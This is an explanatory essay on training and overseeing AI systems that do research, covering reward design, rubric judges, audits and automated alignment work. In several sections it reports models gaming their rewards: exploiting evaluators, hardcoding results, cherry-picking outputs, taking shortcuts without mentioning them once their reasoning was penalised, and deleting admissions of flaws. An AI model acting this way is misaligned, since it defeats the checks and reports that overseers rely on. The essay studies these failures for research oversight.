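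Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy, advice or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing to the owner if the builder spends no time on the unmeasured part, that the builder will do some work without a bonus, and that the builder finds an hour on either part equally tiring. They prove that, among contracts that pay a wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, the best one sets the bonus to zero.

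A builder on a fixed wage doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the owner's wishes. But with any bonus for punctuality, however small, an hour spent on finishing early pays more than an hour spent on detail, so the builder spends no time on detail and the job is worthless. This holds even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, whereas economists often explain weak bonuses by workers' dislike of an uncertain income.

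The closest equivalent of a fixed wage in AI training is to leave a score out of the reward, so that the model keeps its existing habits. This only helps if those habits are good, since a model that already invents results will keep inventing them if training doesn't reward accuracy.

The result also depends on the tasks competing with each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the case for a bonus is stronger. Research tasks can either help or compete with each other. Keeping clean logs makes it easier to notice a strange result, but spending a week tuning a program for a higher score leaves less time to ask whether the score means anything.

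Another of their results suggests addressing this problem by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offering strong bonuses only for the measured tasks. A developer could similarly train one model to run experiments and leave the choice of experiments to a second, but the developer would still need a way to train the second model.

### One unit of effort

Suppose an AI researcher has one unit of effort for each paper. It spends a fraction a on the checkable part, such as running the code and reporting the numbers correctly, and 1 − a on the rest, such as choosing a question and interpreting the answer. Let the paper's quality be √(a(1 − a)). Quality is zero if either part gets no effort and peaks at 0.5 when each gets half.

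If the reward is a, training pushes the model to put all its effort into the checkable part, which gives a = 1 and a quality of 0.

Now suppose the developer adds a judge who can recognise good work on the other part but gives it only half as much weight. The reward becomes

√a + 0.5√(1 − a).

Because of the square roots, each extra bit of effort on a part adds less reward than the one before. The model gets the most reward when a little more effort would add the same amount on either part, which happens when 1/√a = 0.5/√(1 − a). This gives a = 0.8, and quality is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. So even a judge with the wrong weights recovers most of the lost quality.

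The judge may also mistake polish for substance. Suppose confident prose and attractive figures earn the same credit as a good interpretation for half the effort. The model then gets the most reward by putting two thirds of its effort into the checkable part, one third into polish, and none into substance, so quality returns to 0. The reward still rises from about 1.12 to 1.22, so a developer who watched only the reward would think that the model had improved.

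In this simple model, polish replaces substance completely if it is even slightly easier to produce. Real models and judges won't behave so neatly, but the example shows why a judge's weights may matter less than how hard it is to fool the judge.

### Rewarding an idea by its score

An execution reward avoids judges by running what the model proposes and using the score. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, used one to train a model that proposes research ideas. A language model turns each written idea into changes to an existing program, and the system runs the changed program. The reward is the resulting score, or zero if the code fails.

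They set two tasks. One was to find a better way of training a small language model to solve mathematics problems, and the reward was the model's accuracy. The other was to train a small model to predict text as well as possible in 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 divided by the model's prediction error.

Training raised the average reward on both problems, from 0.253 to 0.343 on the mathematics problem and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the other, but the best idea in each round did not improve. Si and colleagues point out that discovery depends more on one excellent idea than on many safe ones, so raising the average is the wrong goal.

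Even after training, the average proposal scored worse than the unchanged program that the model was supposed to improve, partly because the average counts failed code as zero. The unchanged mathematics program scored 0.480, and the unchanged text program had an error of 3.255, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.307.

The model had mostly learned to propose ideas that run. In the text problem, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round either replaced one standard way of rescaling the network's internal signals with another or averaged the network's weights from several points in training. By the end, 119 of 128 ideas made one of these two simple changes. The model also thought for less time before answering. Ideas that followed longer thinking had more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated.

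Suppose an AI system can implement ambitious ideas only 40% of the time and simple ones 90% of the time. When implemented, an ambitious idea scores 0.60 and a simple one 0.48. If failed attempts score zero, the average reward is 0.24 for the ambitious idea and 0.43 for the simple one. Training will favour the simple idea, although a researcher looking for the best method would prefer to try the ambitious one several times.

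Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer thinking, penalising similar ideas and showing the model its earlier attempts. They stopped these runs after seeing no clear early gains, so the remedies may deserve a longer test. Trehan and Chopra gave models a description that matches this study and asked what to try next. Si and colleagues had favoured improving the agent that implements the ideas, so that complicated ones could succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to change the learning objective, because over 90% of ideas already ran. But that rate is for all ideas combined, and complicated ones ran less often.

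The same scores were more useful for searching than for training. Si and colleagues had unmodified models propose ideas, kept those that beat the starting program, and asked for new variants and combinations of them. Within ten rounds, accuracy on the mathematics problem rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task. The time needed to train the text model to a fixed standard fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. A search can keep one success and discard the failures, whereas the training averaged over all attempts. The comparison somewhat favors search, because the searches used Claude and GPT-5 and the training used a much smaller model.

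Execution scores also need protection from the model. While building the text problem, the team found several times that models had changed the network so it could see the words it was supposed to predict. They fixed this by freezing the evaluation and making the network predict one word at a time. Some of the systems that Meng and colleagues audited had exploited their evaluators in similar ways.

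Success may also be too rare to learn from. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives an agent the data, evaluation scripts and older methods from a recent paper, withholds the paper's new method, and tests whether the agent can beat the older ones. An agent using GPT-5 did so in only 1 of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the withheld method. Many training methods, including the one Si and colleagues used, train a model by comparing several attempts at the same task. If each attempt has a 1 in 15 chance of success, all eight attempts in a group of eight fail 58% of the time. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the model learns nothing from such a group. Stronger models succeed more often, and partial scores help, but partial scores again require deciding which parts to reward.

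Execution rewards work best when the score is itself the goal. Ding and colleagues cite FunSearch, a system that ran every program a language model proposed, kept the good ones and made advances in mathematics. Proof checkers offer the same advantage for theorems. For most research questions, though, somebody has to choose a score that stands in for the goal.

### Replica and Faraday

In August 2026, a team at the AI company Inherent tried to reward more of what makes research good. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Replica, a set of 310 tasks drawn from 100 well-known papers. In each task, an agent has to replicate one results figure. The agent gets the paper with that figure removed, internet access, an hour, and a seventh of a powerful graphics processor. If the original experiment was too large, the agent has to design a faithful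 smaller version. The team trained a model, Faraday, on 242 tasks from machine learning papers and kept 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to the sciences for testing.

Falck and colleagues regard replication as "inherently non-verifiable", so they did not reward an agent simply for matching the hidden figure, though that would have been easy. An agent can draw the right curve without running the right experiment, and a good experiment at a hundredth of the original size may give a somewhat different curve. The paper being replicated also leaves out details, which can often be filled in in more than one reasonable way. No program can decide from the figure alone whether the agent's choices were sensible.

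They used a rubric judge instead. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a list of criteria without seeing the original figure, which keeps it from dwelling on axis ranges and exact values. The criteria cover five dimensions:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the replication supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
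- whether the agent made good use of its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and didn't cheat

The judge, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, gives each dimension a score from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average of these scores. It has ten minutes to inspect the original figure, the agent's code and its history, and the full execution trace, and it can rerun the code. The agent never sees the criteria. During training, the team averaged three independent judgments of each attempt and had the judge identify which of the agent's steps deserved the most credit.

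Access to the code matters because an attempt can take a shortcut and still produce a good-looking figure. One task was to replicate a figure about Voyager, an agent that learns skills in a game and then uses them on new tasks. Claude's best attempt wrote the necessary skills into the program in advance, so it didn't test whether an agent could learn them. In another task, a neural network had to learn to produce a regular pulse. GPT-5.5 steered the network towards the pulse from the start and then chose a moment in training when the result looked right. Faraday's coding assistant also tried to set the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

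Faraday, a small model with 27 billion parameters, directs GPT-5.5, which writes the code. On the test tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's and 8% higher than that of GPT-5.5 working alone. It beat both on 60% of test tasks and 73% of training tasks. Before training, the same model with the same coding assistant was the weakest agent tested, so training clearly improved it. Claude also rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times using the judge's feedback, but this didn't close the gap with Faraday.

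The same judge supplied the training reward and measured the improvement, which weakens these results. In the example with polish, such a measurement would have shown a gain while quality fell to zero. GPT-5.5 also wrote Faraday's code and judged it. This could have helped Faraday against Claude, but it can't easily explain Faraday's lead over GPT-5.5 itself.

Falck and colleagues therefore asked twenty people with completed or ongoing PhDs from top universities to rank attempts. They produced 117 rankings, with the paper, the hidden figure, the code and the transcript in front of them. In one study, agreement measured by Kendall's tau was 0.19 between the judge and a human, 0.30 between two humans, and 0.66 between two runs of the judge. This means that the judge and a human put about 60% of pairs in the same order, two humans 65%, and two runs of the judge 83%. A simpler judge, which used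 one prompt for every task, had a tau of 0.15 with humans.

These figures come from tasks chosen because the two judges disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. The judge's consistency can also be a drawback, because a model can learn to exploit an error that the judge makes every time, while random errors tend to cancel over thousands of attempts.

In another study, people preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases. Ranking the three at random would have put Faraday first about 14 times. However, the team had picked cases where the judge gave Faraday a large lead, so the study supports the judge's verdict in those cases but, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show that people prefer Faraday on average.

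The scores for each dimension also limit what one can conclude about rigor. Faraday did better than its rivals at reproducing the figure and supporting the claim, but only matched Claude on integrity and on implementing the method faithfully. The examples of more careful work come from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads. When the team showed four replications to the original papers' authors, they praised some of the work but complained about a test problem that was too easy, convoluted code and poor writing.

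Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole attempt afterwards may discourage cheating, because a score fixed in advance gives the model a stationary target. That may be true of a single task, where the model can't see the criteria. Over a long training run, though, the same judge applies the same five dimensions to every attempt, and the model can gradually learn from its rewards what scores well. Earning a high score through polish takes more effort when the judge opens the files than when it reads only the report. The more important question is whether it takes more effort than earning that score through substance, and the human studies are too small and too selective to settle it.

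### Waiting for citations

Even a good judge of replications can't tell whether the original result mattered. Later citations give some indication, but they come too late for ordinary training. The longer of the two training runs by Si and colleagues had 68 rounds of 128 ideas each. If a developer turned every idea into a paper and waited two years for citations before starting the next round, the run would take 136 years and produce 8,704 papers.

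A faster method is to train a second model to predict citation counts, using papers that already have citations, and to use its prediction as an immediate reward. This predictor could be fairly accurate on papers by people and still make a poor reward, because the model being trained could raise its predicted count without having better ideas, for example by moving every proposal towards a popular topic. Correcting for topic would prevent this, but the model could still raise the count in other ways, such as by using a bolder title or making a broader claim.

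A developer can test the predictor on papers published after its training data ends. This test is useful, but the people who wrote those papers weren't trying to get a high score from the predictor. Once a model has trained against the predictor, the old accuracy figure no longer applies, and the developer has to wait for new papers to measure accuracy again. If trained models write a large part of the literature, even waiting may not help, because their papers will cite each other on the topics these models tend to choose, making the predictions come true.

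Slow signals such as replication are more useful for testing a reward than as the reward itself. A developer could take 100 papers the model wrote before training and 100 it wrote after, have other researchers repeat the studies with new data, and see whether more of the later ones replicate. If the reward rose but the replication rate didn't, the model has probably learned to get higher scores from the judge without producing more reliable findings. This test would take months and be expensive, but the developer would need to do it only once per training run.

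### Pressure on written reasoning

Instead of rewarding good prose, developers can penalise bad signs in it. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes mentions a plan to take a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Developers can learn a lot from these remarks. In October 2026, Google reported on a training run in which the written reasoning could affect the reward.

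Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Terms connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

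Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning and 126 at the end, a rise in line with the signs in the solutions. It would have taken about 11 silently at first and 46 at the end, roughly four times as many, while the number it discussed would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall is larger because it is in the number of terms, so the model may still have mentioned many shortcuts but used fewer of the obvious words.

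In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that when the grader could see the reasoning, pressure on that text caused the model to stop mentioning them. The reason shortcuts increased is less clear, since models often learn more of them as training goes on. The run was also small and didn't produce a released model.

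A rubric judge could put the same pressure on a research paper as on private reasoning. Fei and colleagues found many agents that recognised a serious flaw in their own work and described it in a review section. If the judge takes off marks for every flaw a report admits, an agent can recover them by repairing the experiment or, with much less work, by deleting the admission. If the judge instead finds the flaw in the code and takes off the same marks whether or not the report mentions it, deleting the admission gains nothing. The judge could even give a little credit for admitting the flaw, as long as an honest account of a bad experiment never earns more than a good experiment.

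### Gates and rankings

Some researchers doubt that checks on the artifacts should decide the value of a study. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, examined 23 recent papers that link signs an AI can detect to research quality. Hullman separates two uses of such signs. Integrity filtering means checking whether a study is what it is presented as, for instance whether the results can be reproduced and the references exist. Epistemic filtering means using signs of rigor, such as robustness, replication or a preregistered plan, to decide which studies are more valuable. Hullman considers AI well suited to basic integrity checks but objects to turning signs of rigor into decision rules without saying what they are supposed to measure.

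Each sign can mislead. A method that beats its rivals only because test data leaked into training will keep beating them in every replication with the same leak. A real improvement can fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small. The share of reasonable analyses that support a claim isn't the probability that the claim is true, because somebody chose those analyses rather than sampling them at random. Requiring a registered plan favours questions that are easy to specify in advance over exploration. Hullman suggests that a demand for consistent gains might have discouraged early work on language models, which did well on some tests and badly on others.

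Hullman, citing Holmstrom and Milgrom, also expects researchers to shift effort towards whatever the filter detects and away from things like better theory. Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't remove the problem, because busy reviewers tend to rely on a flag they have no time to investigate.

How useful a sign of research quality is depends on the decision being made. Using a statistical model fitted to psychology studies, Hullman calculated how much a reviewer gains from knowing whether a result was significant or had replicated. Both facts helped the reviewer judge whether an effect was large compared with the noise, but neither helped in judging whether its direction was right. A fact can be unhelpful in this way when the reviewer is already confident. For example, if 95% of reported directions are right and a failed replication lowers that to 85%, a reviewer who accepts any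 direction more likely right than wrong will accept it either way.

One reply to this objection is that a check can work as a gate, rejecting work that fails a necessary condition and treating everything that passes alike. A paper with an invented reference fails, but a paper with 60 real references gets no more reward than one with 20. This removes the incentive to keep improving something that is already good enough, and it is close to the integrity filtering that Hullman accepts.

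In the example with one unit of effort, suppose the developer sets a gate that requires a to be at least 0.4 and then rewards only the other part. The model will put exactly 0.4 into the checkable part and 0.6 into the rest, and quality will be about 0.49, better than the 0.4 from the mixed reward. But if polish takes less effort than substance, the model will pass the gate, put the remaining 0.6 into polish and produce a worthless paper. A gate can keep out a particular kind of bad work, but the developer still needs an honest judge for the rest.

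Good work must also be able to meet the condition. Si and colleagues gave failed code a zero, which was in effect a gate, and it pushed the model away from complicated ideas because those failed more often. Requiring a result to survive 90% of alternative analyses carries the same risk, because a new method may work only under conditions that nobody yet understands. Requiring every reference to exist is safer, since ambitious papers don't need invented references.

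## Overseeing automated research through its artifacts

A gate that keeps bad work from earning a reward in training can also help an overseer decide which finished studies to trust. An overseer, such as a conference, a funder or an AI company's safety team, usually has more studies than people can read. Machines can check whatever can be verified from the artifacts, which leaves people more time to read the rest. In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to divide the work like this, and some conferences tried it on real papers.

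### Code-first peer review

Referees usually read the paper first and open the code later, if at all. In *Review the Code, Not the Story*, Chen (2026) proposes that computational researchers submit their code, data, experiment scripts, competing methods and a claim manifest instead of a paper. For each claim, the manifest gives a one-sentence statement, the script that tests it, the measure, the methods to compare and the expected direction of the result. It also states the research problem and the known limitations. Chen requires a manifest because the code doesn't show what the researchers meant to contribute, and an AI that had to guess might make something up.

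An AI system controlled by the conference carries out the first seven of eight steps:

1. Check that the submission has the required files and a well-formed manifest.
2. Rebuild the software environment, and record any repairs. A submission that runs only after heavy repair shouldn't get the same reproducibility status as one that runs directly.
3. Inspect the code for faults such as typed-in results, leaked test data and unfair baselines.
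4. Run the experiments and record the commands, random seeds, hardware and outputs.
5. Extract the results and compare their direction with the manifest.
6. Match each claim with its evidence and give it a status.
7. Write a paper-like summary in which each important empirical statement links to the code, logs or results behind it.
8. Human reviewers read the summary and the supporting reports, hear the authors' replies, and decide.

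Authors can't edit the summary. If it is wrong, they can correct the code or manifest, or point to the file the AI misread, and the system then writes a new summary.

Chen illustrates this with an invented scheduler, a program that decides the order in which messages pass through a busy network. The example compares it with FIFO, which sends messages in order of arrival, and EDF, which sends the message with the earliest deadline first. One measure is the p95 delay, which 95% of messages don't exceed.

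| Claim in the manifest | What the AI system could run | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler lowers the p95 delay when traffic comes in bursts | Five random seeds, all with synthetic traffic | Accepted within a narrower scope |
| It maintains throughput when the network loses data | Three seeds, with losses of up to 40%, but EDF failed at 40% | Partly supported |
| It also works in real 5G networks | Nothing, since there was no script, field data or hardware test | Unsupported |

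The AI system accepts the first claim only for synthetic traffic. For the second, a person may have to find out why EDF failed. A bug in the paper's implementation of EDF would make the comparison unfair, but if EDF can't cope with such heavy losses, the failure counts in favour of the new scheduler. The third claim, which in an ordinary paper might have appeared as a hope in the conclusion, is the easiest to assess because its manifest entry lists no script.

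A reviewer can't tell from any of these labels whether the scheduler is new or whether anyone needs it. Chen leaves those questions to people, along with others such as whether a simplified network model is acceptable.

Nobody has yet deployed this system. Chen's caution about AI's abilities rests partly on a 21% score on the hardest version of CORE-Bench. Agents have since solved it, so the rebuilding and rerunning are probably more practical than Chen assumed. The summary is still an AI-written narrative, though, and reviewers who don't follow the links could repeat the AI's mistakes. Chen also lets authors write an ordinary article after acceptance, and the 5G claim could reappear in it unless somebody compares it with the manifest.

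### Recording the research as it happens

A claim manifest describes finished work, so it doesn't have to include abandoned attempts. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) want researchers to keep a fuller record from the start. This record, which they call an Agent-Native Research Artifact, is a folder with four parts: the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code and settings, a branching history of decisions and dead ends, and the raw results. Each claim is linked to the experiments that test it, and each experiment to its results.

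An AI assistant fills the folder at the end of each working session, using the conversation between the researcher and the coding agent. It labels each entry by origin, such as the researcher's idea or the AI's suggestion. A suggestion keeps its label until the researcher confirms it.

The folder then goes through three levels of checking. A program confirms within seconds that the required fields exist and that every link works. A language model spends minutes judging whether the cited experiments support the claims, without running anything. Finally, an agent spends hours or days running small versions of the central experiments, without access to the reported numbers. Human reviewers then concentrate on significance, novelty and taste.

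Liu and colleagues tested the second level by planting five errors in each of 23 of these folders. The language model found 95 of the 115 errors (82.6%). It caught every claim that cited a non-existent experiment, every exaggerated claim and every claim that relied on an approach the history listed as a dead end. But it found only 5 of the 23 orphans, which are experiments recorded as testing a claim that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues recommend checking for orphans with a short program, which could find every one by comparing two lists.

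The language model was better at finding errors than at grading the work. For 17 of the 23 folders, it rounded the average score up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. Even when it flagged a planted error as critical, it didn't lower the score as much as its instructions required. Liu and colleagues suggest having the model list the faults and a program calculate the verdict from that list.

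They also compared agents that reproduced published work from these folders with agents that used the paper and its code. Weighted by difficulty, the agents with the folders met 64.4% of the requirements and the others met 57.4%. However, the folders included details from expert checklists written for judging reproductions of the same papers, and the agents without the folders had no access to those checklists. Part of the gain may come from this extra information rather than the format.

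### An audit that asks the authors

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a less radical approach, which the organisers of STAI-X 2026 used on accepted papers before publishing them. Authors still wrote ordinary papers, but they also filled in a checklist with a row for each experimental table or figure. Each row gave the command to run, the expected output and running time, and how closely the numbers should match. It also stated whether the released files could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all.

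One AI agent then had up to 30 minutes to check each result. A second agent judged whether the authors needed to explain or repair anything, and a person approved each request to the authors before it was sent. In an invented example, a paper's table gives errors of 0.80 and 0.60, but the code prints 0.64 and 0.36. The author replies that the script left out a square root, and adding it makes the numbers match.

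The audit covered 133 tables and figures in 36 papers. The agents got new output from the code for only 48 of them, often from a reduced version of the experiment. The most common obstacle was a lack of time or computing power, which limited the check for 68 results in 27 papers. The conference sent authors 20 requests. Seventeen were about results for which the code produced no output, and three were about results where the code ran but the output was incomplete or didn't match. Fourteen of the 20 requests were about missing code, nine of them for the same paper.

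All ten teams that received requests updated their code, and two also revised their papers. The conference eventually closed every request, but in six cases the agent recommended closing the request after confirming that the authors had supplied the missing code, without fully reproducing the result.

The agents weren't very consistent. Dong and colleagues repeated the audit three times on the ten papers that had received requests, which contained 39 results. The agent requested action from the authors on 22 results the first time, 25 the second and 21 the third. With blank checklists, the numbers rose to 28, 29 and 27.

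Fewer requests could mean that the authors' explanations prevented pointless complaints, or that the checklists led the agent away from real problems. There was evidence of both. For one paper, the checklist pointed to a script that assembled a table from saved results, and all three agents that had the checklist stopped there. An agent with a blank checklist looked at the code that generated the data and found that it used a different threshold from the paper's. An overseer could run the audit with both the authors' checklist and a blank one, since authors' instructions can bias a checker much as a published number can.

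People also corrected the agents. One agent reported that a calculation was missing, but a reviewer found it elsewhere in the submitted code. Dong and colleagues cite a similar mistake in a project that reproduced papers from ICML, another machine learning conference. The project's organisers withdrew an accusation against a paper after noticing that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Such mistakes are a good reason to have a person approve a complaint before the authors see it.

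### What overseers can inspect today

All of these methods depend on what researchers release. Of the 24 automated research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with seeds or traces and only 38% reported a novelty check. The survey also found that 67% disclosed how they selected the results they reported, but an overseer can't check that description without a trace.

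Ding and colleagues had one person classify all the systems from the full texts and a second person reclassify ten of them from the abstracts alone. The two agreed 90% of the time about released artifacts, 60% about both novelty checks and the selection of results, and 50% about how autonomous a system was. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the rates for novelty and selection as rough indications. They also didn't test whether the released code runs, so the 83% is an upper limit on how many systems an overseer could rerun from public code.

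When records are missing, an audit often can't reach a verdict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, examined claims by four research systems on three tasks. Among other things, they checked whether the program a system tested was the method it described. They confirmed 2 mismatches among 114 such claims from three of the systems and couldn't verify 86. Among 122 claims from the fourth system, Xcientist, they confirmed 1 mismatch and couldn't verify 7.

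Wang and colleagues built Xcientist to keep the records that this audit needs, so its lead is unsurprising. They also limited the effort spent on each audit, so a longer search might settle more claims. The results for the other three systems are more informative because they show how misleading a single failure rate can be. An overseer needs to count confirmed mismatches separately from missing records, since the 86 unverified claims would make these systems look terrible if treated as false and nearly perfect if ignored.

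### Who keeps the logs and who checks them

Even a complete log is weak evidence if the research agent wrote it. A log entry such as "tested the other settings, no effect" is itself a short narrative. In the design by Liu and colleagues, a language model selects which events in a session to record, so any attempt it fails to select will be missing from the history.

The overseer needs a record that the agent didn't write to learn how many attempts came before the final result. The computers that run the agent's commands can save every command and its output where the agent can't change them. The agent's own log is then useful as an index to this record. Chen's proposed reruns would also produce a reliable record, but they start after the original work is finished, so they can't show the original attempts.

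STAI-X used one model, GPT-5.5, for the first round of its audit, so the agent that reviewed a finding probably had many of the same blind spots as the agent that made it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, warn that shared weights, training data and training methods can make the work of AI agents more correlated than the work of different people.

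A second checker adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. A model from another company may help, but it was probably trained on much of the same text. An overseer can measure the overlap by planting known faults, as Liu and colleagues did, and counting how many both checkers miss.

### When full reruns cost too much

Some experiments are too expensive for an overseer to repeat them all. Liu and colleagues propose running smaller versions and checking only whether the result points in the same direction. This can catch a method that never works, but it won't reveal when a method that helps a small language model does nothing for a large one.

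Chen would combine a reduced set of experiments with full reruns of a sample. The sample is more likely to catch a fault when faults are common. Suppose an AI system has run 100 experiments and the overseer repeats 10 of them, chosen at random. If 20 of the 100 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 90%. If only 5 are wrong, the chance falls to 42%. Random samples are good for judging whether a system's work is generally reliable, but if an important decision depends on one particular experiment, the overseer should rerun it.

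### Research that leaves little to run

Chen acknowledges that code-first review may disadvantage theoretical and qualitative work. Much research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has this problem. For example, a researcher might argue that a certain training method won't give an AI hidden goals, even once it is far more capable than people. There may be no code to run, and no safe experiment could settle the question, so the narrative, with its assumptions and reasoning, is the research result.

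AI companies may hand much of their alignment research to AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people should try to automate this work. Human researchers may be too slow if AI advances quickly, so he thinks an early goal should be to build AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith considers evaluation a central difficulty and suggests starting with empirical research, because experiments provide feedback and people can check the work more easily. Progress there could then help with conceptual research. For example, experiments might show how to train models to explain their reasoning honestly, so that people could trust those models' arguments more. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of working but also sees "a lot of ways we can fail".

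One reply, in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is that research to make AI more capable has outside measures of success, such as revenue and, later, the world's production of chips and electricity. Only human judgment, which may be faulty, can show whether alignment research has succeeded. People can also retry a failed attempt to make AI more capable, whereas a failure of alignment may be permanent. The commenter concludes that alignment research may be inherently harder to automate, however hard people work on it.

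Another critic objected to how developers are likely to train such AIs. As Carlsmith restates the objection, training AIs to seek long-term human approval would produce good work on many tasks, but the alignment failure that matters most is an AI takeover, and nobody could penalise the AI after one.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Even the empirical research Carlsmith would start with involves fuzzy questions. An overseer can rerun a test in which a model answered honestly. But whether the model will also be honest after its release, when the stakes are higher, is a fuzzy question that the overseer can't settle by checking the code. Even when an experiment is perfectly reproducible, a human or an AI must still judge the most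 important inference.

Combining the results of several experiments is also difficult. Suppose three safety tests each catch an unsafe model 80% of the time. If their misses are unrelated, an unsafe model will pass all three only 0.8% of the time. But suppose all three rely on the assumption that the model can't tell it is being tested, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong, in which case the tests catch nothing. An unsafe model will then pass all three about 11% of the time. Each test may be sound under its stated assumption, but it is a mistake to treat them as three independent pieces of evidence.

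Bowkis and colleagues conclude that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. They expect AI's errors to be harder to spot than people's, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Science usually corrects such errors eventually, as when later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon the nineteenth-century belief that light travelled through an "aether". But an AI company may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error in its safety assessment.

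This is a theoretical argument, and Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often such errors would occur. Kirgis and colleagues' test of two AI-written papers offers some support, because the agents supplied code that reproduced every result but drew conclusions that the evidence didn't justify. Carlsmith's plan could still work if people can judge the step from experiment to conclusion well enough, or can train AI to judge it. Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to train AI for this. Developers could train it on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't, or split a hard judgment into parts that people can check. Neither method is ready, and the second doesn't yet handle correlated evidence well.

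An overseer can ask for a claim manifest that lists the assumptions behind a conceptual argument. Machines can test some of these assumptions or check part of the argument in a proof assistant. Somebody still has to read the whole argument, because an assumption the author didn't notice won't be on the list.

### When outsiders get only the narrative

Sometimes the artifacts exist but the public can't see them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,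 2026) reports a wide uncertainty range for this estimate, roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

METR could publish these conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible because details of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors. But METR also writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside researchers might have reached different conclusions if they had been able to see it.

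Anthropic's own reports have the same limitation. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and that readers saw these only in summary.

Anthropic's next report, in August, shows how much a summary can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with that number, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower one, such as 1.3.

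In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody could have made this comparison from the public report alone.

For most readers, METR's assessment is itself a narrative, though one written by an outside organisation that saw the evidence. METR made it more useful by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If a second evaluator with the same access worked separately and reached the same conclusion, outsiders would have some evidence that the conclusion didn't depend on METR's judgment alone, even if Anthropic published none of the data.
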